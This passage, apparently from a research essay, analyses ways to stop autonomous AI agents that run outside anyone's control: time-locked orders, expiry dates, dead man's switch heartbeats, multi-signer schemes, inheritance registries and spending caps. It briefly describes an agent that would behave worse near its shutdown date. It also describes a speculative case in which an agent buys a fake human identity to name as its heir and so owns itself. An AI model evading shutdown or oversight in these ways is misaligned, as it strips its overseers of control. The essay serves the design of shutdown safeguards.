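A method of encryption that works by the passage of time might seem to solve the clock problem altogether. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, set out to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it until a chosen period had passed. Their puzzle hides the message's key *K* behind a long calculation. The sender chooses two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*. If the solver's computer can perform *S* squarings a second and the delay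 should be *T* seconds, the sender sets *t* = *TS*, picks a random number *a* and publishes

*C* = *K* + *a*^(2^*t*) (mod *n*)

Anyone who wants *K* must work out the second term and subtract it. The sender knows *p* and *q*, so they can first reduce 2^*t* to a manageable size, modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). The sender then erases both primes. Everybody else has to start with *a* and square repeatedly, *t* times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one.

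The delay set by a time-lock puzzle is approximate because it depends on the speed of the solver's machine, and it begins only when somebody starts computing. In 1999, MIT published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings and had a target date of 2034. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it 15 years early after three and a half years of computing.

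When precise timing matters, Rivest and colleagues recommend trusted parties who publish decryption keys on a schedule. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) describes a practical version built on the League of Entropy, a network whose members jointly publish a signature for each time interval. Each signature is also the key to any message locked until that time.

Both methods make unreadable data readable, whereas a shutdown must take away code and keys that the agent's machine can already read. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that ordinary cryptography cannot do this because a server can never prove that it has kept no copy. *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022) applies the same limit to timed release and concludes that a sender cannot revoke a conventional time-locked message.

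Quantum data are an exception because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) describes a scheme in which the recipient of an encrypted message can prove they have deleted it, so that it stays unreadable even if the key later becomes known. But the recipient still has to choose to delete it. The scheme also works only for messages the recipient has not yet decrypted, and a running agent needs its data in usable form. The paper leaves to future work the case of data that can be used while still encrypted.

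A time lock can still deliver a stop instruction on schedule. Before launch, a deployer could sign an order cancelling the agent's credentials, time-lock the order until 1 March and destroy the unlocked copy. From that date, anyone could open the order and send it to the service that issued the credentials. Enforcement would still be conventional, because the service would have to carry out the order. TEE_HEE's seven-day timer similarly released a secret, the account's password, and left the rest to a human.

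Rivest and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who hands the mortgage lender a series of encrypted payments, one of which opens each month. A deployer could also use this method to give an agent twelve monthly instalments of money or short-lived credentials, with nothing for a thirteenth month. Each set of credentials would have to expire at the end of its month, or the agent could keep using the old ones.

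### How much harm an expiry prevents

A simple model gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose a sound agent fails at a constant rate λ, nobody notices, and it then does harm continuously until it expires at time *H*. If it fails at time *x*, the harm lasts for *H* − *x*. Averaging over all possible moments of failure gives

expected harmful time = ∫₀ᴴ (*H* − *x*) λe^(−λ*x*) d*x* = *H* − (1 − e^(−λ*H*))/λ

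The term after the minus sign is how long the agent is expected to work properly. With λ = 0.01 a day, an agent left running would fail after 100 days on average. The last column of the table shows the harmful time over a year if the deployer replaces each expired agent with a new, working one.

| Life of each agent | Expected harmful time per agent | Expected harmful time per year of service |
|---|---|---|
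| 7 days | 0.24 days | about 12 days |
| 30 days | 4.1 days | about 50 days |
| 365 days | 268 days | 268 days |

For short lives the formula is close to λ*H*²/2, so halving an agent's life cuts its expected harmful time to about a quarter. But every replacement takes work. If one replacement causes a loss of *c* and one harmful day causes a loss of *d*, the lifespan that minimizes the combined loss over time is roughly √(2*c*/λ*d*). At the same failure rate, that is about 14 days when *c* equals *d*, and between four and five days when *c* is a tenth of *d*.

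The low figures in the last column depend on the new agent being sound. If the deployer instead renews the old agent every week without inspecting it, a failed agent continues to do harm through every later renewal. The expected harmful time over a year is then 268 days, the same as with no weekly expiry. Inspecting at each renewal, catching half of the failed agents and replacing them with sound ones would reduce this to about 34 days.

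A good record is weak evidence for renewal if the agent produced the record itself. Zhang and Zhang show that letting an agent earn more authority through such evidence may give no better security than granting it maximum authority at the start. Human inspection can also become a formality. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Many of those requests may have deserved approval, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that frequent requests cause fatigue and lead people to grant blanket permission. Requiring renewal every week could therefore lead people to approve renewals without inspecting the agent.

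The failure rate of 0.01 a day only illustrates the formula; nobody has measured it for self-sovereign agents. An agent with a design fault may be harmful from its first hour, in which case the harm lasts for the whole of *H*. If an agent becomes less reliable as it accumulates memories, a short life helps more than the formula suggests. The formula also treats every harmful day alike, although an agent may do all its damage in one irreversible payment. Finally, it assumes that the agent actually stops at *H*, leaves no successor and does not behave worse because it knows it will soon be shut down.

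### Sunset clauses and who renews them

A sunset clause sets an end date but lets a body postpone it. Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records for foreign-intelligence investigations, had one. Congress passed the act in October 2001 and set the section to expire at the end of 2005. It then extended the section repeatedly, sometimes for years. Two consecutive extensions lasted only about five weeks each while members argued over the terms.

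From 2006 the government used Section 215 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The public learned of this only in June 2013, through Edward Snowden's disclosures, so Congress extended the section in 2010 and 2011 without public scrutiny of its most important use. The next deadline had more effect. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day the USA Freedom Act restored it until December 2019 but ended the bulk collection. After one more extension, it lapsed on 15 March 2020 because the House and the Senate never agreed on a final bill. Investigators could still use it for investigations that had begun before the deadline.

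Sunset clauses repeatedly forced votes on renewing the programme, but those votes changed it only after legislators and the public knew what it involved.

Ethereum's "difficulty bomb" is a similar case in software. The network's computers originally competed to add blocks to the ledger through heavy calculation, known as mining. In 2015 the developers added a rule that would make mining exponentially harder, so that the old network would eventually slow almost to a stop and everyone would have to move to a planned replacement. The replacement was late, so developers postponed the bomb six times between October 2017 and June 2022. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022.

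The people subject to the deadline could change it, and they did so whenever it became inconvenient. But they couldn't ignore the bomb for long. By the first postponement, blocks were taking about twice as long as normal, and each postponement required operators across the network to install new software.

Zcash, another cryptocurrency, used a stricter version in its original node software, zcashd. Each release shut itself down at a set block number, about 16 weeks after publication. Blocks arrive at a fairly steady rate, so the software could use the block number as a clock and did not have to rely on the machine's date. Operators who wanted to continue had to install a newer release with a later shutdown block, so each renewal brought in new code that developers had had a chance to repair.

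The code was public, so a determined operator could delete the halt and compile the rest. The halt therefore guarded more against neglect than against defiance. If the code ran in an attested enclave, outsiders could detect such a change. Zcash is the better model for an agent that nobody controls. The agent's deployer would have no power to extend the expiry date, and anyone who wanted the service to continue would have to launch a new version under a new attestation.

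### Expiry by accident

An expiry date can take effect when nobody wants it to. Mozilla checks and signs add-ons for its Firefox browser, such as ad blockers and password managers. Firefox accepts an add-on only if a chain of valid certificates supports its signature. Mozilla failed to replace one certificate in that chain before it expired on 4 May 2019. Over the following hours, Firefox disabled most users' add-ons, although nothing was wrong with the add-ons themselves.

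This was a nuisance for many people but dangerous for some. In Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for people who need anonymity, the safety check disabled NoScript, an add-on that blocks web page code that could help identify users. Mozilla issued a new certificate and began sending it out within hours through a channel it normally used for experiments. It then released an updated browser.

A sealed agent would have no developer like Mozilla to repair it. It would also depend on the certificates of the services it uses, its domain registration, its prepaid hosting and the keys to its language model, all of which can lapse on dates its deployer never chose as kill conditions. The first to lapse may become the agent's real expiry date, possibly while it holds a customer's money or has open orders. A deployer can reduce this risk by listing those dates before launch and setting the deliberate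 expiry early enough that the agent has time to settle its business while its credentials still work.

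## Dead man's switches: stopping when the humans fall silent

A dead man's switch stops an agent when an expected human signal, called the heartbeat, fails to arrive. Unlike an expiry date, it doesn't require the deployer to guess at launch how long the agent should run. An ordinary off switch works only if somebody uses it. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and was trapped by the steps. The escalator had a marked red stop button beside it, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. If an agent's humans have died, fallen ill or lost interest, nobody will press its off switch, but their inaction will trigger a dead man's switch.

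### The heartbeat protocol

Before launch, the deployer writes one or more public keys into the agent's attested program. Anyone can use a public key to check a signature, but only the signer holds the matching private key needed to make one. The signer signs a short message at regular intervals, such as every week, and sends it to the agent. The program checks the signature and resets its timer. Outsiders who read the code can see how many keys keep the agent running, but not necessarily who holds them.

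A signature alone doesn't show when somebody made it. A signer could prepare ten years of heartbeats in an afternoon and leave a computer to send one a week, and the agent might then outlive the signer by a decade. Numbering the messages prevents anyone from reusing an old one but doesn't prevent this. As in remote attestation, the remedy is a nonce. The program publishes a new random one every week and accepts only

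heartbeat = Sign(*private key*; *agent's identifier*, *week number*, *nonce*)

Nobody can sign the nonce before the program publishes it, and the identifier prevents a heartbeat for one agent from keeping another running. An agent that cannot reach its signers directly could use the League of Entropy's latest public signature as the nonce, since nobody can predict that either, but the agent would then also stop if the League stopped publishing signatures.

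The machine's host carries the heartbeat messages, so it can block them. The host can already unplug the machine, but that is reversible, whereas a blocked heartbeat might lead the program to erase its keys permanently. The host loses this power if a key service receives the heartbeats itself.

The deployer must also decide how many heartbeats in a row the signer may miss, and how long the grace period afterward should last. During the grace period the program can warn the signers and the agent's customers, refuse new work and close open orders.

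When the grace period ends, the agent can simply pause and keep its keys, so that a late heartbeat can restart it. A false shutdown then loses only the time spent paused. But the pause can last indefinitely, and somebody who finds the signer's private key on an old laptop years later could restart the agent. Erasing the agent's keys prevents this but makes every false shutdown permanent. A sensible compromise is to pause the agent first and erase its keys only after a much longer silence, perhaps six months.

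### How many heartbeats to allow

Suppose the signer has a 2 per cent chance of missing each weekly heartbeat, and each week is independent of the others. If the agent stops after one miss, the chance of a false shutdown within a year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.98^52 ≈ 65 per cent

If the agent stops only after *k* missed check-ins in a row, the chance that it stops is roughly *np*^*k*, where *n* is the number of check-ins and *p* is the chance of missing each one. This approximation holds as long as the result is small. For two misses it gives 52 × 0.02², or about 2 per cent.

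This also makes the agent slower to stop when the humans really have gone. With an interval *T* between heartbeats and a grace period *g*, the agent stops between (*k* − 1)*T* + *g* and *kT* + *g* after the humans fall silent. The table leaves out the grace period.

| Misses in a row before the agent stops | Time from silence to shutdown | False shutdown within a year, independent misses | False shutdown within a year, clustered misses |
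|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 7 days | 65% | 42% |
| 2 | 7 to 14 days | 2% | 23% |
| 3 | 14 to 21 days | 0.04% | 12% |

The third column assumes that a signer who missed last week is no more likely than usual to miss this week. In reality they are more likely to, because somebody who is in hospital on Monday is often still there the following Monday, and somebody who has lost a private key will miss every heartbeat from then on.

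In the last column, the signer still misses 2 per cent of heartbeats overall, but each miss has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another. This is not an extreme case, as it amounts to about one absence every two years, lasting two heartbeats on average. The one-miss rule becomes somewhat less likely to stop a healthy agent, because the same number of misses falls into fewer episodes, but the two-miss rule becomes more than ten times as likely to do so. A deployer should therefore base the allowance on the longest absence the signer might plausibly have. No allowance helps with a lost key, which requires a spare key or a second signer.

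How much the delay matters depends on the purpose of the switch. Hu and Fangting expect an agent to behave as usual for a while after its owner's death and then to drift, as its models change, its memory fills and the market rewards some of its habits over others. A few extra weeks matter little if the switch is meant to prevent that drift, but they may matter a great deal if the agent is already doing harm.

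### What spacecraft do with silence

Spacecraft operators have long used similar timers, because a failed receiver can put a spacecraft permanently beyond their control. Intelsat lost contact with its television satellite Galaxy 15 once before it had such a timer and once afterwards, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

In April 2010 the Galaxy 15 satellite stopped responding to commands but kept rebroadcasting whatever signals reached it. It drifted along the crowded orbit above the equator, and Weeden's *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (2011) counts 15 manoeuvres that other satellites made because of it between May and December. On 6 December its signals briefly interrupted a data feed to the US National Weather Service.

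As a last resort, Galaxy 15's command unit would reset once the battery had drained completely, "as it was designed to do", according to Intelsat's statement in SpaceRef's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*. Clark (2010) reports in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* that engineers first expected the reset in August. They thought the spinning wheels that kept the satellite facing the Earth would reach their limit, and that it would then turn away and lose power. Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites’ broadcasting ability* (2010) explains that time in the Earth's shadow had slowed this process. The reset came on 23 December.

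Intelsat and the manufacturer then wrote new software that shuts down the transmitter if the satellite receives no specific ground commands for 21 days, according to *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* (Space News, 2011). Intelsat lost contact again on 10 August 2022 and regained it only briefly. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022) quotes Intelsat's notice to the US communications regulator that the transmitter would switch off automatically unless a command arrived by 31 August. Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) reports that the transmitter switched itself off on that date, although Intelsat said that the company had "muted" it.

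In 2010 the transmissions continued for more than eight months, until they were ended by a physical process whose timing nobody could predict accurately. In 2022 a timer ended them after three weeks, and the operator could announce the end in advance. The timer controlled only the transmitter, so it did not stop the drifting.

The two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, have a timer that responds to silence in nearly the opposite way. Ludwig and Taylor explain in *Voyager Telecommunications* that controllers usually send a reset command every week. If no valid command arrives within a set period, the probe's computer treats this as a failure of its own equipment and switches to spare parts. It runs through this sequence up to four times. If there is still no command, it starts a stored programme of observations and transmits the results until the spacecraft stops working.

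On 6 April 1978, fault-protection software on Voyager 2 switched from the main receiver to the backup, which had a failed component. Controllers switched back to the main receiver, but it soon failed too, and for a week they could not command the spacecraft. The software then returned to the damaged backup, which controllers have used ever since by tuning their signal to within 100 hertz of the right frequency. Without the second automatic switch, they would presumably have lost command of Voyager 2 before it reached Jupiter.

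Ludwig and Taylor note that a mistake at a ground station can also set off the timer. The spacecraft can't distinguish a forgotten command from a broken receiver, because both produce the same silence. An agent's program has the same problem when a heartbeat fails to arrive. Voyager can safely continue because it endangers nobody, but an agent that could do serious damage needs to stop by default. Its program could still retry as Voyager does, by checking a second network route and a second key service before treating the humans as gone.

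### The return of the off switch

Whoever must send the heartbeat can stop the agent by withholding it, so a dead man's switch restores, after a delay, the power to stop the agent that the builders wanted to give up. Under the two-miss rule, a signer who wants to end the agent has to wait between one and two weeks, plus any grace period.

This power is narrower than an administrator's, because the signer cannot give the agent new orders, read its memory or spend its money. But if the signer is also the deployer and the shutdown routine returns the agent's funds to the deployer, the signer can cash out by going silent. The token buyers Hu and colleagues interviewed feared that a founder would do this. Returning the money to the depositors instead would remove the incentive.

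Other people could also stop the agent through the signer. A competitor could pay the signer to stay silent, or a court could order it. Silence is hard to investigate because it leaves no signed record, as an order to stop does, and a signer who withheld a heartbeat on purpose can claim to have been ill. A heartbeat therefore makes it easy to disguise a wrongful stop as an accident, and Perez treats wrongful stopping as a failure in its own right, alongside the failure to stop.

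A delayed off switch is better than none for anyone worried mainly about a misbehaving agent. It is a defect only if the deployer has promised that nobody can end the agent at will. A deployer who makes that promise while holding the only heartbeat key is misleading the people who rely on it.

Sharing the heartbeat among several signers reduces any one person's power. If a valid heartbeat needs signatures from *m* of *n* people, any *m* can keep the agent running and any *n* − *m* + 1 can stop it. The next table applies this to an agent that stops after one missed heartbeat and has three signers, each of whom independently misses 2 per cent of weeks.

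| Signatures needed | Signers who can keep the agent running | Signers who can stop it | False shutdown within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | any one | all three together | 0.04% |
| 2 of 3 | any two | any two | 6% |
| 3 of 3 | all three together | any one | 96% |

Requiring all three signatures makes accidental shutdowns almost certain and lets any one signer stop the agent. Requiring only one nearly eliminates accidental shutdowns, but a single signer who profits from a harmful agent can keep it running against the wishes of the other two. Requiring two of three is a reasonable middle, provided that the signers don't share an employer, building or signing software whose failure would stop all three from signing.

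Groups of signers shrink over the years as members die or lose interest. If nobody can replace them, an agent that needs two of its three signers stops for good once two have gone, which gives it a rough lifespan. Anyone who can appoint new signers effectively controls the heartbeat, so outsiders need to read the appointment rule as closely as the timer.

### Signals that show only that someone is alive

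A deployer could also take away the signer's discretion by using a signal that people rarely withhold. For example, the program might count any payment from the signer's personal wallet as a heartbeat, so that the signer could stop the agent only by giving up the wallet or dying.

This makes the off switch much weaker, but the signal also means less. A living owner may have forgotten that the agent exists, or may desperately want to stop it, and the agent would keep running either way. Evidence that somebody is alive and in control can also be wrong, as has happened on railways.

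On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve near Waterfall, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found a high probability that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver soon after he left the station. The train kept accelerating at full power and reached about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit. The train had a dead man's system, which should have cut the power and applied the brakes unless the driver twisted a handle or held a foot pedal in its middle position.

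The system worked correctly when investigators tested its components after the accident. Its designers had assumed that an incapacitated driver would press the pedal too hard or too lightly. But this driver weighed about 118 kg. When volunteers of his build pretended to be unconscious in a simulator, the weight of their legs alone held the pedal in position. An instructor had reported the same problem in November 1988, the year the trains entered service. In 1991 the manufacturer accepted that this could theoretically happen, but only with a driver heavier than 115 kg. Nobody corrected the problem in the following 12 years.

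Some conscious drivers had also defeated the pedal by wedging a flagstick against it. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars of a random sample, although maintenance staff may have made some of them. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from the system. If a heartbeat is tiresome to send, its signers will be tempted to defeat it too, most obviously with a program that signs every new nonce automatically. Freshness checks cannot detect this because each signature really is new, so passing them shows only that a computer is working.

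Some other trains in New South Wales already had a vigilance control, which requires the driver to respond at intervals. If the driver doesn't respond, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm and finally applies the brakes. A study for the official inquiry concluded that such a device would have prevented the accident. The investigators advised against relying on the device alone, since a train could overturn in less time than the shortest warning cycle.

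The equivalent for an agent would be a heartbeat that requires some attention, such as a correct answer to a question about what the agent did that week. This would expose a signer who had stopped watching, but a language model could answer such questions as well as a person. Hu and Fangting likewise say that any test of whether a signer is human is only as strong as its resistance to increasingly capable agents.

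### Agents that outlive their owners

Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* also responds when the humans fall silent, but it does so by finding the agent a new owner. They call an agent without an owner feral, after domesticated animals that have gone wild. Free-ranging cats in the United States kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year because they are good hunters. By analogy, an ownerless agent could do harm with abilities that work as its builder intended. If so, the owner's absence is worth using as a trigger even when the agent shows no fault.

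One paper gives three options for an agent whose owner has gone: terminate it, set it free or pass it on. Its fictional standard makes inheritance compulsory, and a registry collects attestations of owners' deaths. Once the registry accepts that an owner has died, the named heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership. The agent keeps trading throughout. The idea extends a real Ethereum proposal, ERC-7878, which lets an heir receive a person's digital tokens after the death is announced and a waiting period passes.

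Playing both attacker and defender in dialogue with language models, the two designers found three attacks on the proof of death:

- **False death:** someone forges certificates or bribes the people who attest deaths, and takes over the agents of a living owner.
- **Suppressed death:** someone keeps a real death out of the registry, so the agent runs on and whoever holds the owner's keys collects its earnings.
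- **Induced death:** a contract that transfers valuable agents when a named person dies gives the beneficiary a reason to kill that person.

In response, they require several independent attesters, each with a deposit to lose. They also slow the transfer and add a waiting period in which the owner can cancel it by proving that they are alive. These measures work well against false death. They are less effective against suppression, because an attacker who can silence one attester may be able to silence several. They do nothing against murder, because a real death passes every check.

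Stricter identity checks also make a false identity more valuable. In the last round of the game, an agent sets up an empty organisation, buys identity credentials and hires people to take the biometric tests. It then names the fictional person as its heir. The registry lists a verified human owner, but the agent in effect owns itself. The game is speculative design, so it shows how such a registry could fail but not how often it would.

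If the owner's absence ends the agent, a false report of death no longer wins the attacker an agent, although it could still destroy a competitor's. Concealing a real death becomes harder if the trigger is a missing heartbeat signal, because the attacker must control the dead owner's key to sign a new one every week, not just hide a death certificate. Murdering the owner no longer lets the killer inherit the agent, but the agent's rivals or victims might still gain from the death of its only signer, which is another reason to have several.

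The case for inheritance is stronger when people depend on the agent. If it holds their deposits or runs a service they need, a sudden shutdown could hurt them more than a change of owner would. Hu and Fangting leave open what should happen to an agent that no heir will accept. A deployer could offer the agent to a named heir during the grace period and shut it down if the heir declines or doesn't answer. An heir who accepts would start sending heartbeats with a new key, and could later shut the agent down by no longer sending them.

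## Spending caps and running out of money

A spending cap responds to an agent's payments, whereas expiry dates and dead man's switches take no account of what the agent does. Model queries, servers and most outside services cost money, so a limit on spending also limits activity. A cap is easy to write and doesn't require judging whether the agent is behaving well. However, it works only while the agent has no other source of money and needs money to do harm.

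### Caps and starting funds

A cap of $50 per transaction limits the damage from one mistake, such as a misread price, but the agent can still make any number of $50 payments. A cap of $100 a day limits how fast the agent can lose money, but it resets daily, so the agent can still spend $36,500 in a year. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can also spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after. Applying the cap to the previous 24 hours instead prevents this.

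A lifetime cap never resets. With a cap of $7,300, this agent can buy nothing more after a year, or sooner if it spends faster. A starting fund of $7,300 sets the same limit until a customer pays the agent. The payment adds to the fund but doesn't raise the lifetime cap, which counts only money going out.

| Limit | Example | What it limits | Does it end the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | $50 a payment | The largest single loss | No |
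| Per period | $100 a day | The rate of loss | No, unless reaching the limit also halts the program |
| Lifetime | $7,300 in total | All purchases | Yes, once anything prepaid runs out |
| Starting fund | $7,300 in the wallet | Purchases from the original money | Only if income doesn't replace it |

Even under a lifetime cap, an agent can prepay for ten years of hosting on its first day and keep running for a decade after it reaches the cap. The deployer can prevent this by making the agent halt when it reaches the cap. The cap must also cover every wallet the agent can use, so one program should hold all the agent's payment keys. A cap set in cryptocurrency is exact, but its buying power changes with the exchange rate. A cap set in dollars avoids this but depends on a price feed, which may be wrong.

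### Budgets as contracts

A more detailed design comes from Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, who describe an agent's assignment as a contract with seven parts:

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ)

*I* and *O* specify the input and the required output, *S* lists the skills and tools the agent may use, and Φ gives the criteria for success. The other three parts set the limits. *R* is a set of budgets, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of work and $5 of other costs. (Tokens here are the word fragments that language models read and write, not crypto tokens.) *T* sets a start time and a duration. Ψ lists the events that end the contract whether or not the work is finished: using up any one budget, running out of time, an unrecoverable error and cancellation from outside. Cancellation lets someone stop the agent while it is running, so a deployer giving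 up control would leave it out.

Several budgets help because an agent stuck in a cheap loop may use up its ten rounds long before it runs out of money. Ye and Tan also tell the agent what remains so that it can economise, but they don't rely on it to do so, because earlier research they cite found that models often exceeded a tight budget stated only in their instructions. Instead, a monitor outside the agent adds up what the agent has used after each action and halts it at the limit.

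If the agent hires helpers, their budgets *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on must together fit within its own budget *B*:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

An agent has to divide a step limit among its helpers in the same way. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent as a reserve. An agent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 and give 30,000 to each of three helpers. If the first helper finishes after using 20,000, the unused 10,000 return to the reserve for whichever helper needs them.

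The rule doesn't limit total spending if helpers can earn money and spend it outside their budgets. A helper could then spend more than its parent gave it.

### What the experiments measured

In Ye and Tan's main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems while another tested it and asked for corrections. The pair attempted each problem twice, once with caps and once without. The capped runs allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and the agents received regular reports of what remained. The uncapped runs had no token limit and allowed up to six rounds. The caps reduced average use by 90 per cent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 37 problems (52.9 per cent) with the caps and 42 (60.0 per cent) without them. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

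The 50,000-token cap cannot have caused the saving. Even the uncapped runs used fewer tokens than that on average, and a single run of 50,000 tokens would by itself have produced about three times the variance that Ye and Tan report for the capped runs. The cap therefore never took effect, and the saving must have come from the tighter limits on rounds and model calls, and from the budget reports. The experiment is good evidence that these measures reduce waste, but it did not test a token cap as a kill condition.

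In a second experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, sharing 100,000 tokens per topic. The monitor halted a runaway agent only once, after it had used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000. Ye and Tan report no violations of the delegation rule in the 50 runs, which means that the budgets assigned to the agents never added up to more than the total. An agent could still overspend its own budget, as the halted one did by 40 per cent.

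Tight limits can also cause false shutdowns. When Ye and Tan gave a model 30 seconds per logic puzzle and no extended reasoning, it ran out of time on 26 per cent of the puzzles and solved 70 per cent. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, it ran out of time on 10 per cent and solved 86 per cent. They changed the time and the reasoning together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the looser limit. But most failures under the 30-second limit were timeouts rather than wrong answers.

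### Why one call can overshoot

A monitor usually gets a model call's token count only after the call ends, so a call can exceed the budget before the monitor can refuse the next one. For example, an agent that has used 39,000 of its 40,000 tokens is still within budget, so the monitor allows another call. If that call uses 17,000 tokens, the total reaches 56,000. The overshoot can be as large as the largest possible call, or several times that if the agent makes several calls at once.

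A stricter monitor would reserve the worst case in advance. It would allow a call only if

tokens already used + tokens in the input + maximum output ≤ budget

and release whatever the call didn't use. This prevents overshoot as long as the model service enforces the maximum output, but it may stop an agent that still has enough tokens for an ordinary call. Ye and Tan want model services to offer such reservations themselves, along with a way to stop a call partway through.

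An agent can overshoot its spending cap when a service charges by use and sends the bill later. Direct payments from a wallet don't carry this risk, because the wallet program has the exact amount before it signs the payment. A prepaid account moves the risk to the service, which has its own reason to cut the agent off when the credit runs out.

### The story of the $47,000 loop

Ye and Tan introduce their design with a story about a team that had no caps. Two of its four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan cite a November 2025 TechStartups article for the story. According to Goryachev, that article was based on one person's account, that of Teja Kusireddy.

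ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises a first-hand account by a company called GetOnStack that gives the same details. GetOnStack was developing a product to prevent such failures, and ZenML warns that its account is also a sales pitch. The weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to $25,658, and the summary does not explain the other $21,342. This is one vendor's unconfirmed account. It illustrates how a loop can escalate, but it is weak evidence for the size of the loss and does not show how often such losses occur.

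If the weekly figures are roughly right, a cap of $50 a day would have prevented most of the loss. That is nearly three times the first week's daily average, so it would have left room for normal use, and it would have limited spending over the four weeks to $1,400. ZenML points out that a system can pass every ordinary check of whether it is running while its costs soar. Two agents answering each other would pass those checks, and the bill may be the only sign of a problem.

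GetOnStack also describes agents that loaded an entire set of documents with every request. The agents used 45,000 tokens per request instead of the expected 1,000, and cost $1,350 a day instead of $30. A per-request cap would have caught this on the first request.

### How income defeats a starting fund

A deployer might give an agent $1,000 and assume that it will stop when the money is gone. That is a safe assumption only if the agent earns nothing. Qu and colleagues state the condition under which an agent can pay its own way:

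E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

E[*R*] is its expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for running the language model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and work the agent has to repeat after a failure.

Qu and colleagues found little evidence in April 2026 that agents could meet this condition for long. On a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, even leading agents completed only about 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. Models have improved considerably since then, and an agent needs only one line of work that pays. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a nonstop week. An agent with that income running on that model would have about $32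 left for everything else.

Covering costs on average does not guarantee survival, because a run of bad days can empty the wallet first. Insurers and pension funds have the same problem. *Gambler ruin random walks and brownian motions in reserves modeling* (2021) treats a pension fund's reserves as a quantity that rises and falls at random, and calculates the chance that they ever reach zero. *A Note on the Ruin Problem with Risky Investments* gives a "back of the envelope" formula for insurers. For an agent with starting fund *F*, a positive average daily surplus μ and daily variance σ², it becomes

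chance of ever going broke = e^(−2μ*F*/σ²)

The chance falls exponentially as *F* grows. To lose $1,000, the agent must first lose $500 and then another $500, so the chance of losing $1,000 is the square of the chance of losing $500.

With *F* = $1,000, μ = $5 and σ = $50, the exponent is −4 and the chance of ever going broke is about 2 per cent. In the other 98 per cent of cases, the $1,000 would keep the agent running indefinitely, although a deployer who knows that the agent costs $20 a day to run may expect the money to last only fifty days. The agent is most likely to go broke early on. After a year of average earnings, the balance would be $2,825 and the chance of ever going broke would be about one in 80,000.

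If the agent instead loses $5 a day on average, it is certain to go broke, and the fund lasts *F*/5 = 200 days on average. When it runs out is still hard to predict, because the standard deviation is about 141 days. An agent that exactly breaks even on average satisfies Qu and colleagues' condition but is also certain to go broke eventually. With the same fund and variance, half of such agents would last more than 879 days.

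The formula assumes that the agent's prospects never change and that each day is independent of the last. Real agents can lose their customers to a competitor or their whole balance in one theft, so they would probably run out of money more often than it predicts. But a deployer who relies on this to stop the agent is depending on losses that may never happen.

### Limiting the balance

One remedy is to stop the agent from saving. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement with two wallets, in which an agent passes part of its surplus to its developer whenever its own balance exceeds a threshold. They present this as a way for developers to profit. If the program instead removed everything above the starting fund, the agent could never build up a cushion, and a long enough run of losses would eventually end it. In the same model, its average life would be

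(σ²/2μ²)(e^(2μ*F*/σ²) − 1) − *F*/μ

The table uses the same surplus of $5 a day and standard deviation of $50.

| Starting fund | Chance of ever going broke if the agent keeps its surplus | Average life if the program removes the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 37% | 36 days |
| $500 | 14% | 220 days |
| $1,000 | 2% | 6.8 years |
| $2,000 | 0.03% | about 400 years |

Removing the surplus ensures that the agent eventually runs out of money, but makes it almost impossible for the deployer to choose when. Raising the fund from $500 to $1,000 extends the average life from about seven months to nearly seven years, and the deployer doesn't know μ or σ at launch. A lifetime spending cap is much more predictable, because the deployer can estimate an agent's costs better than its profits.

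If the surplus goes to the deployer, the deployer has a reason to release more such agents and to set the threshold wherever it brings in the most money. Qu and colleagues also describe a single wallet that the developer shares with all of an agent's copies. The developer can stop the copies while they are running by emptying the wallet, so it works as an off switch.

### Why bankruptcy is only a pause

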